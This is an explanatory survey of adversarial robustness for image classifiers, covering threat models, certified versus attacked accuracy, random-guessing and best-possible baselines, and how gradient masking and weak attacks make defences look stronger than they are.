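# Worst-case performance guarantees for classifiers under adversarial attack, and the baselines they are compared with

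## What does worst-case performance mean for a classifier under attack?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Developers train it on pictures whose labels they know, then measure its clean accuracy, the share of new, unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Guessing uniformly at random among K labels is right 1/K of the time, so chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

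Worst-case performance is how well a classifier does when every input is replaced by the most damaging version that a stated set of rules allows. A guarantee is a proof that this performance cannot fall below a given figure. Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary pictures, and it can be high even when the classifier is very easy to fool. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to two independent groups. Battista Biggio, a co-author of the tutorial, showed with colleagues that an attacker could evade a classifier by adding a malicious perturbation to its input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They called an input an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong even though people can hardly tell it from the original.

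*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate but easy to fool. Every picture contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Pictures in the first class are also very slightly brighter at every pixel, and those in the second very slightly darker. A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values labels every picture correctly, because total brightness differs between the classes. But a faint uniform dimming or brightening can flip its answer, and the smaller the original difference in brightness, the fainter the change can be. At the opposite extreme, a constant classifier gives every input the same label, so no attack can change its answer, but its accuracy is poor.

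### What the attacker may do

Which version of an input is most damaging depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows about the classifier, and what the attacker's goal is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

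The perturbation budget is the largest change that the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually measure the size of a change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of ε, the allowed images form a ball of radius ε around the original, and the attacker may pick any image in that ball.

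The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, choosing separately whether to raise or lower each one.

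*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, adopted this budget along with 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. By convention, a change within the budget should leave the true label unchanged. The budgets are not interchangeable. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps produces a change of Euclidean length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

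Real attackers have no reason to stay inside a norm ball. They may rotate a picture, recolour it or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-ball threat model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes within the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Success within the ball does not show that a classifier will withstand realistic attacks.

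The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the whole classifier, including its internal parameters. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defence that really holds against a white-box attacker also holds against one who knows less.

White-box attackers mostly use gradients. In training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. If a step takes the picture outside the permitted ball, PGD moves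 it back to the nearest point inside. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks: two variants of PGD, a search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and a method that needs no gradients.

Adversarial training uses the same tools for defence. The developer attacks the training pictures during training and fits the network to the attacked versions, so that it learns to keep the worst loss inside each ball low. Brau and colleagues point out that the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, so training reduces a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss, and the procedure provides no guarantee.

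### From a worst case to a number

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and Δ for the set of permitted perturbations. Count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Then

robust accuracy = 1 − E[ max over δ in Δ of error(f(x + δ), y) ],

where E stands for the average over inputs. The maximum is 1 as soon as a single permitted perturbation produces a wrong label, however many others are harmless. So robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

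Nobody can usually compute this number for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that with norm balls the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. What researchers can do is close in on it from two sides. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after particular attacks. It can only be too high, because a stronger attack might have found something. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which somebody has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. It can only be too low, because an input may be safe although the proof method fails on it. Leaving the input alone is one of the permitted perturbations, so an attacker who tries everything never leaves more correct answers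 than there were at the start. This gives the chain

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten road-sign photographs correctly before an attack and six correctly after it, and that four of those six are proven to stay correct under any attack the threat model allows. Its robust accuracy on these ten photographs is then 40%, 50% or 60%, because the other two survived this attack but have not been proven to survive every other. A better attack might lower the upper figure, and a better proof might raise the lower one. If some attack left only three correct, there would have to be a mistake in the proofs or the code. If a regulator set a performance floor of 50%, meaning the minimum accuracy the system must keep under the stated threat model, neither the attack result nor the proofs would establish that the classifier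 meets it.

A certificate must accompany a correct prediction. Brau and colleagues stress that it proves only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

Papers and leaderboards often report accuracy under attack as "robust accuracy", although it is only an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues chose to rank models by attacks alone because they judge these upper bounds to be typically much tighter than the lower bounds. This is sensible for comparing models, but the ranking provides no guarantees. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the RobustBench results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, which averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model scored 93.6% clean and 75.28% under attack, so its true robust accuracy is at most about 75%. By comparison, the best undefended model had a clean accuracy of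 99.5%.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack budget. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so a given classifier's robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for a fairly small network design after adversarial training with PGD. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last barely above chance.

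### Worst over what?

People use "worst case" to mean at least four different things. The formula for robust accuracy covers one of them, the worst perturbation of a single input. It takes a maximum over perturbations of each input and then averages over inputs.

Worst-case performance also depends on which types of attack are allowed. Suppose that six of the ten road signs survive small pixel changes and seven survive rotation, but only four survive both attacks. The average over the two attacks is 6.5 pictures, and the more damaging attack alone leaves six. An attacker who can choose between them for each picture leaves four. Croce and colleagues recall that Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting the average over attacks. AutoAttack uses the stricter count, running each of its four attacks only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. However, all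 four work within the same norm ball, so the result doesn't measure robustness to rotation.

Worst-case performance can also be measured by class, as worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst. Suppose five of the ten pictures show stop signs and five show speed limits, and the six still classified correctly after the pixel attack are all five speed limits and one stop sign. Attacked accuracy is 60%, but worst-class accuracy is 20%, a difference that probably matters to a driver relying on the classifier to recognize stop signs.

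Finally, "worst" can refer to the worst test inputs. If each input is scored only as right or wrong, the worst-case score is almost useless, because any classifier that makes a mistake scores zero on its worst input. It becomes informative with a graded loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%, so no single image determines the result.

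### Why random testing does not replace the search

Testing with random noise, even a great deal of it, can miss failures that an attacker can find by following the gradient. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. A tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

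Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial attacks with random noise in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart in CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a German set of traffic signs, and used two pretrained networks for ImageNet. They changed each picture along the gradient until its label flipped, and recorded the Euclidean length of the change. Then they added random noise to the same picture 2,000 times, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the successful attack. In the table, a picture counts as flipped by noise if any of the 2,000 draws changed its label.

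| Test pictures | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet (two networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped by the gradient attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2%, 97.07% |
| Of those, flipped by noise up to 2× as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | not computed |
| Up to 5× as large | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | not computed |
| Up to 10× as large | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5%, 1.4% |

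The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several pairs of classes. The noise rows favor random testing, since a tester who drew noise once per picture would see far fewer flips. The setup also favored the attack, which could make changes up to a Euclidean length of 5, ten times the RobustBench budget, although most successful changes were much shorter.

Near a given picture, the boundary between two labels is often close to flat, and the shortest way across it is a single direction. A random change in d dimensions spreads its length over all of them, so only about 1/√d of it falls along that direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary curves little, random noise must be about √d times as large as the adversarial perturbation to change the label. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about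 400 for an ImageNet picture, which fits the low ImageNet figures in the table.

Sutton and colleagues prove a related bound. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ in n dimensions, the chance that the noise crosses the boundary is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10 and noise five times the attack's size, the bound is roughly 3 in 10²⁸. The measured rates are far higher, perhaps partly because real boundaries bend and because the attack searched along only one gradient direction, so the true boundary can be nearer than the recorded distance. The bound explains why random noise rarely crosses the boundary, but it poorly predicts how often this happens in a real network.

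Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also considered an attacker who may search only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, where the factor drops to √(d/m). An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which can still be hard to see in a photograph. Their measurements on four networks agreed with the formula to within about 10% on average.

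When Sutton and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, even large noise did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Random testing assesses probabilistic robustness, which means correctness on all but a small stated fraction of randomly drawn perturbations. This may be the more relevant property where the only threat is sensor noise, but it is much weaker than worst-case robustness. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the gradient attack changed the predicted labels of about nine in ten of the pictures that the networks had labelled correctly. Random noise up to twice as large left the labels of nearly all of those same pictures unchanged in 2,000 draws.

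## What do random guessing and the best possible classifier score under attack?

A robust accuracy of 40% is hard to judge without two baselines. One is the score of a rule that ignores the picture, which any useful classifier should beat. The other is the highest score any classifier could reach against the same attacker, which may be well below 100%.

### Rules that ignore the picture

Suppose a classifier ignores its input and draws one of K labels uniformly at random after the attacker has altered the image. The attack cannot affect the draw, so the expected accuracy stays at the chance level of 1/K at every attack budget. This is 0.1% on ImageNet and 50% with two classes.

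A random label is right only some of the time, so the definition of robust accuracy needs a small extension. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, let the attacker choose the perturbation that maximises the expected error, without knowing which label the classifier will draw. If p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives picture x the label y, then

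robust accuracy = E[ min over δ in Δ of p(y | x + δ) ].

For an ordinary classifier, p is always 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. For a uniform guess, p is 1/K everywhere, so the minimum is also 1/K.

A constant classifier scores the share of its chosen class in the test data at every budget. A rule that ignores the picture and predicts class k with probability q_k scores q₁π₁ + … + q_Kπ_K, where π_k is the share of class k. This is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest one. Someone who knows the shares can reach that maximum by always predicting the most common class.

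Guessing uniformly among K classes is safer when the class proportions are unknown, because it scores 1/K on every class and therefore on any mix of classes. *Extreme classification* (2026) studies rules that use one example from each of two classes to decide which class a third example came from. If the third example is equally likely to come from either class, some fixed rule beats 50% whenever the classes differ at all. If an adversary picks the third example's class, a fair coin flip is the only fixed rule that guarantees 50% for every pair of differing classes.

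### Why a trained classifier can score lower

A trained classifier's answer depends on the picture, and the attacker controls part of the picture. If every ball contains even one point that the classifier mislabels, robust accuracy is zero, however well the classifier does on the originals. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks can often reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, even on tasks where machines outperform people. Accuracy can also fall below chance. Sutton and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that chose between two classes, so random guessing would score 50%, but the attack changed about nine in ten of the networks' correct answers.

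In ordinary testing, a two-class classifier that is right 5% of the time is very useful, since reversing every answer makes it right 95% of the time. Reversing the answers fails under attack because the attacker adapts to the reversed classifier. If the original has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the reversed version is right on only 5% of unaltered pictures, so its robust accuracy is at most 5%.

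Random guessing can also lose its protection if an attacker can predict the guesses. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can reproduce them. If the program computes its guess from the seed and the picture together, an attacker who knows the seed can work out the guess for any altered picture before submitting it. With ten classes, each altered version has a nine in ten chance of getting a wrong label. The chance that ten different versions all get the right one is one in ten billion, so robust accuracy is practically zero.

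If the guesses come from a fixed list, regardless of the picture, changing pixels doesn't affect them. But an attacker who knows the list and can choose which picture to submit next can cause an error by submitting a picture of a truck when the next guess is "cat".

Carlini and colleagues allow a classifier to keep its random values secret if it draws them fresh for each input and the attacker knows their distribution. They don't allow it to keep secret a single fixed random vector added to the network's outputs, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one. Even fresh randomness preserves a random guesser's accuracy only if the attacker gets a single attempt. If the attacker can resubmit the same picture, a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes will give a wrong label within three tries 99.9% of the time.

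With fresh randomness, the same picture can also get different labels on different occasions, which is a problem for critical decisions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to avoid this for classifiers that add random noise to their input. If the developer fixes enough noise draws in advance, the resulting deterministic classifier has, with high probability, a loss under attack closely related to that of the original. This doesn't work for pure guessing, because fixing the guesses in advance produces a predictable rule that an attacker can exploit.

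### Beating chance is a weak test

If a classifier scores below chance under some attack, a developer who cared only about that attack would do better to guess at random. As a compromise, the developer might consider using the classifier for some pictures and guessing for the rest.

Take a ten-class model with 95% clean accuracy and 0% attacked accuracy. For each picture, the system uses the model with probability q and otherwise guesses, making the choice after the attack. The attacker can affect only the model, so

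clean accuracy = 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q)

attacked accuracy = 0 × q + 0.10(1 − q).

| How often the system uses the model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 80% | 78% | 2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 27% | 8% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |

Using the model 80% of the time lowers clean accuracy by 17 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2 points. The mixture reaches 10% accuracy under attack only if it never uses the model. The same is true for any model that scores below 10% under attack, because the mixture's score is a weighted average of the model's score and 10%.

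Scoring below chance under attack is a serious failure, and random guessing can't fix it. But beating chance is weak evidence of robustness, because a ten-class model with 11% robust accuracy does so and still misclassifies 89% of pictures under attack.

A classifier can score twice the chance level while being useless for most classes. Suppose it can tell animals from vehicles under any permitted attack, but can't tell one animal or one vehicle from another. It answers "cat" for every animal and "truck" for every vehicle. On CIFAR-10 it scores 20%, because it gets every cat and truck right and every image from the other eight classes wrong.

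Chance accuracy also depends on the number of classes. A robust accuracy of 1% is ten times chance on ImageNet but a tenth of chance on CIFAR-10, which is one reason some robustness scores subtract the chance level.

### Constant answers on unbalanced data

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each class, so a classifier that always gives the same answer does no better than random guessing. Safety-critical data are often much less balanced. Suppose a car's software cuts camera images into small crops and checks each one for a pedestrian, and that 95% of the crops contain none. A classifier that always answers "none" misses every pedestrian but scores 95%. It is trivial to prove that no attack can change its answer, so its certified accuracy is also 95%.

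The table compares this rule with three others on 100 crops, five of which show a pedestrian. The last row shows a hypothetical detector that keeps 80% accuracy on both kinds of crop under attack. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and c for a missed pedestrian.

| Rule | Pedestrians found | Empty crops labelled correctly | Overall accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 0% | 100% | 95% | 5c |
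| Always "pedestrian" | 100% | 0% | 5% | 95 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5c + 47.5 |
| Detector | 80% | 80% | 80% | c + 19 |

The detector's overall accuracy is 15 points lower than that of always answering "none". If errors are weighted by severity, the detector does better than "none" once a missed pedestrian counts as more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 76 times, always answering "pedestrian" does better than the detector, although a car that brakes for every crop would also be useless.

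Overall accuracy mostly reflects how many empty crops the test set contains, so a baseline comparison on unbalanced data needs the accuracy on each class and some statement of how serious each kind of error is.

### Randomizing between trained classifiers

A defender can also randomize between trained classifiers rather than labels. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied when this helps, with spam and malware filters in mind. They first showed that if a defender can efficiently learn a filter from data, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can efficiently learn to imitate it.

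Suppose the defender has two classifiers that disagree on a fraction D of inputs, and uses the first with probability p. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one of the classifiers and crafts an input that it gets wrong. If the defender happens to use that classifier, the attack succeeds. If the defender uses the other one, the model assumes that the attack succeeds with probability 1 − D. The overall chance of success is therefore

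1 − (1 − p)D if the attacker targets the first classifier, and

1 − pD if the attacker targets the second.

The attacker picks whichever is larger. The defender's best choice is p = ½, which makes them equal and lowers the attacker's success rate to 1 − D/2. The calculation doesn't involve the clean accuracy of the two classifiers, so the defender should use each half the time even if one is clearly better.

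The benefit is small when both classifiers are good. Two classifiers with 5% error each can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more and would do better by this measure. Vorobeychik and Li call this conclusion remarkable, but they warn against deploying poor classifiers because of it. They take it as a sign that a model that includes only targeted attacks leaves too much out.

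Vorobeychik and Li reach the opposite answer for indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad range of inputs, as much spam does. In the simplest version, an attack spoils a share f of inputs whichever classifier the defender uses. A classifier with clean error e then has error e + f(1 − e). This is lower for the more accurate classifier, so the defender should use that one every time. Randomizing can still help if it leads the attacker to target the classifier that is harder to manipulate, but they expect this to matter in few practical cases.

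They also tested imitation on the Enron emails, training two filters on separate halves of the features and switching between them at random. This made the filters harder to imitate, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew, because the two filters became more alike.

The half-and-half result depends on the attacker targeting one classifier at a time. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an attacker who can find an input that fools both will succeed whatever p is. White-box attackers can search for such inputs when the targets are image classifiers.

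*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attacks on a classifier as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. It proves that the game has no equilibrium if both sides are deterministic, because at least one side can always do better by switching strategy, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier outperforms it. On CIFAR-10, the paper's randomized defence was 55% accurate against a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

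*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which randomness helps. Three equally likely pictures belong to three different classes. The perturbation balls of each pair overlap, but no altered picture lies in all three balls. A deterministic classifier can protect a picture only by giving its label to everything in both of its overlaps, which leaves the other two pictures exposed, so robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomized classifier can choose between the two possible labels in each overlap with equal probability. Each picture then gets its correct label with probability at least 1/2, so robust accuracy rises to 1/2.

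If all three balls share a point, the advantage disappears. The probabilities of the three labels at that point add up to 1, so the average score over the three pictures can't exceed 1/3. A uniform guess and a constant answer both achieve 1/3 without using the picture.

Dai and colleagues show that, with two classes, deterministic classifiers achieve the best possible robust accuracy on any finite set of inputs. The general advantage of randomizing that Pinot and colleagues proved must therefore depend on how they set up the game, so it does not mean that randomizing always helps.

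Randomness can also limit how much an attacker can lower a classifier's accuracy. Pinot and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value before classifying. If the attacker moves the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the distribution of noisy pictures shifts by the same distance. The old and new distributions still overlap, and no later processing can make them easier to tell apart. The probability of any label therefore changes by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attack can't lower accuracy by more than this amount either.

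When σ equals the attacker's budget, the bound is about 38 percentage points. The paper reports CIFAR-10 models with more than 82% clean accuracy and guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5. More noise lowers the bound but also hides more of the image. With unlimited noise, the attacker has no influence, but the classifier also ignores its input.

### The best score any classifier could reach

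For some pairs of pictures, no classifier can guarantee the right label on both under attack. Suppose a stop sign and a speed limit sign look similar enough that the attacker can turn both into the same altered picture. A deterministic classifier gives that picture one label, so it gets at least one of the two signs wrong. If the attacker can move a picture by a distance of up to ε in a given norm, this happens whenever the two originals are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can move each to the midpoint.

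Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact limit for two equally common classes. For a finite set of pictures, the calculation uses a graph with a dot for each picture and a line between any two pictures from different classes whose balls overlap. A matching is a set of lines that have no dot in common. Under attack, the classifier gets at least one of the two pictures on each line in the matching wrong. Since no two of these lines share a picture, the number of lines in the matching is a lower bound on the number of errors.

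Suppose there are ten equally weighted pictures, five of stop signs and five of speed limits. Stop sign 1 conflicts with speed limits 1, 2 and 3, and stop sign 2 conflicts with speed limit 3. Three of these four conflicts involve the same stop sign, so the largest matching has only two pairs, for example stop sign 1 with speed limit 1 and stop sign 2 with speed limit 3. Every classifier therefore gets at least two of the ten pictures wrong under attack, and robust accuracy can't exceed 80%.

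A classifier can reach 80% here. It leaves the first two stop signs unprotected, answers "speed limit" throughout the balls of all five speed limits, and answers "stop" throughout the balls of the other three stop signs. None of these eight pictures conflict, so all eight are safe. With two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem in graph theory guarantees that the smallest set of pictures whose removal ends every conflict is as large as the largest matching, so a classifier never has to leave more pictures unprotected than there are pairs in that matching.

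With n pictures in each class and m pairs in the largest matching, the best possible robust accuracy is 1 − m/(2n). If the budget is large enough for every picture to be matched, m = n and the limit is 50%, the same as a coin flip. The attacker can also use the matching without knowing anything about the classifier, by changing both pictures in each pair into the same altered picture.

With more classes, several balls can meet at one point, so matching pairs is no longer enough. Let q_v be the probability that the classifier gets picture v right under the worst attack, and p_v that picture's weight in the data. Dai and colleagues find the best classifier by maximising the sum of p_v q_v, under the constraint that the q_v add up to at most 1 for every group of pictures from different classes whose balls share a point. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but it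 becomes very large for real datasets.

A constant classifier is sometimes optimal. If one of three mutually conflicting pictures carries at least half of the total weight, no classifier beats always giving that picture's label. In the pedestrian example, always answering "none" would be the most accurate strategy possible if the budget let the attacker pair every pedestrian crop with a different empty one.

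The limit can also be calculated for whole distributions instead of finite samples. Suppose each picture is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and +2. Without an attack, the best rule is to split at zero, which is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 1 can shift each curve by 1 towards the other, which moves the centres to −1 and +1 and lowers the best possible accuracy to 84.1%. With a budget of 2, the attacker can make the curves coincide, and the best possible accuracy is 50%.

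Bhagoji and colleagues show that in higher dimensions the best classifier can change with the attack budget. When features are independent and have equal noise, an ℓ∞ attacker can erase the difference between the classes in any feature whose class averages are within the budget of their midpoint. The best classifier under attack ignores such a feature, even though using it would improve clean accuracy. The slight difference in brightness in Fawzi and colleagues' toy example is a feature of this kind.

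*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) proves how quickly the limit on robust accuracy approaches chance when the pictures in each of two equally common classes cluster around a centre. Suppose the centres are a distance d apart, and at most a fraction a(t) of each class lies farther than t from its centre. Then every classifier's error under attack is at least ½ − a((ε − d)/2) once the attack budget ε exceeds d. For example, if the centres are 2 apart, the budget is 6 and 1% of each class lies farther than 2 from its centre, no classifier can exceed 51% robust accuracy. A budget that large would let the attacker move a picture well past the other class's centre, so the result mostly describes attacks that change the true label.

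### Estimates on real pictures

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal computed the limit for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they took 2,000 training pictures from each of classes 3 and 7 and looked for the largest matching. They concentrated on ℓ2 attacks because the classes were so well separated under ℓ∞ attacks that the limits were of little interest. Adversarially trained networks scored below the limit, and the gap grew with the budget. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging at a budget of about 1.5, far below the budget at which the limit reached chance.

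*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, a follow-up by Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, used a faster algorithm and 5,000 training images per class. The best possible classifier made no errors on these images for ℓ2 budgets below about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, an eighth of the CIFAR-10 threshold.

Dai and colleagues extended the estimates to more classes. For aeroplanes, birds and ships in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 pictures per class, they found an attack budget at which the best possible robust accuracy was close to 100%. At that budget, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, could not get much above 40%. Guessing uniformly among the three classes scores 33%.

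For all ten classes the exact calculation was too large, so they bounded the limit from both sides. At small budgets the two bounds nearly met, which also means that randomized classifiers could gain little over deterministic ones. They then compared the limit with the best certified models on a leaderboard at the time:

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Best certified accuracy (2023) | Limit for any classifier |
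|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.52 | 73% | 100% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 20% | 100% |

These gaps suggest that overlapping classes are not what restricts current classifiers' scores at ordinary budgets. However, the limits rest on generous assumptions. The best possible classifier can be any function, however large or hard to find, and it can be chosen using every picture on which it will be scored. A rule that memorised the training pictures and gave the right label throughout each ball would score 100% on them if no balls from different classes overlapped, but it might be worthless on new pictures.

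A finite sample can also miss conflicts, because two classes may come very close to each other in places where the sample contains no pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the minimum loss rose as they added pictures, and they warn that their figures don't describe the full population.

The limit computed from a sample is, on average, at least as high as the limit for the whole population, because the best classifier for the sample can fit its chance patterns. A computed limit of 80% would therefore be fairly strong evidence that high robust accuracy is out of reach, while a limit of 100% is much weaker evidence that it is achievable.

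Collecting more pictures is unlikely to give a reliable estimate of the limit soon. Dohmatob points out that the number of samples needed to estimate it generally grows exponentially with the dimension, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions. The limit can also be very sensitive to small changes in the data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the best possible robust accuracy is 1/3, but it is 2/3 for some distributions arbitrarily close to the original.

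## How do baseline comparisons reveal that a defence does not work?

If an attack fails to change a label, there may be no permitted perturbation that changes it, or the attack may have been too weak to find one. The reported score is the same either way. Attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack overstates the robustness of a weak defence.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. One published defence had 32.32% accuracy under the version of PGD its developers used to test it, 8.16% under an improved version, and 0.71% under an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

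Testing a defence has been compared to proving a theorem. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in one line, without having to prove the opposite. Similarly, if a baseline comparison shows that a sound evaluation could never produce the reported score, the reader knows there is a mistake somewhere without having to invent a stronger attack.

### Gradient masking

A common reason for a weak attack is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that cause errors. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to an ordinary network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of 8 can push almost any value to a neighbouring multiple, which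 changes the network's input by 16, so the attacker has as much influence as before, and perhaps more.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence called k-Winners Take All that deliberately masks gradients. In each layer, the network keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of how the network behaves nearby.

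Developers can also mask gradients by accident. Carlini and colleagues note that a weak form of adversarial training can produce a network that resists the one-step fast gradient sign method almost perfectly, because the gradient near each picture points in a direction that does not help the attacker. The network may still fail against other attacks, so testing it only with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness.

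Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. A white-box attacker can do anything an attacker without gradients can, so a good gradient-based attack should find at least as many errors as a gradient-free one. If the gradient-free attack finds more, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of masking. By the same reasoning, PGD with many steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, since two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images.

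### AutoAttack and its limits

Developers used to choose their own attacks and settings such as the step size, and a bad choice made the defence look stronger than it was. AutoAttack removed much of this freedom. Its two forms of PGD adjust their own step sizes, and its gradient-free attack can find errors that masked gradients hide. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and obtained lower accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

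AutoAttack can also expose bad runs of a training method that usually works. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when the network's output changes under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some runs score far better under PGD than under AutoAttack. Talluri lists the batch size, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty among the settings that can lead to masking. Developers therefore still have to test each network they train, even with a well-tested method.

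However, AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, and a new defence may happen to block all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for adaptive evaluation, in which testers study how the defence works and design attacks to defeat it. They consider non-adaptive attacks of very limited use as tests. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

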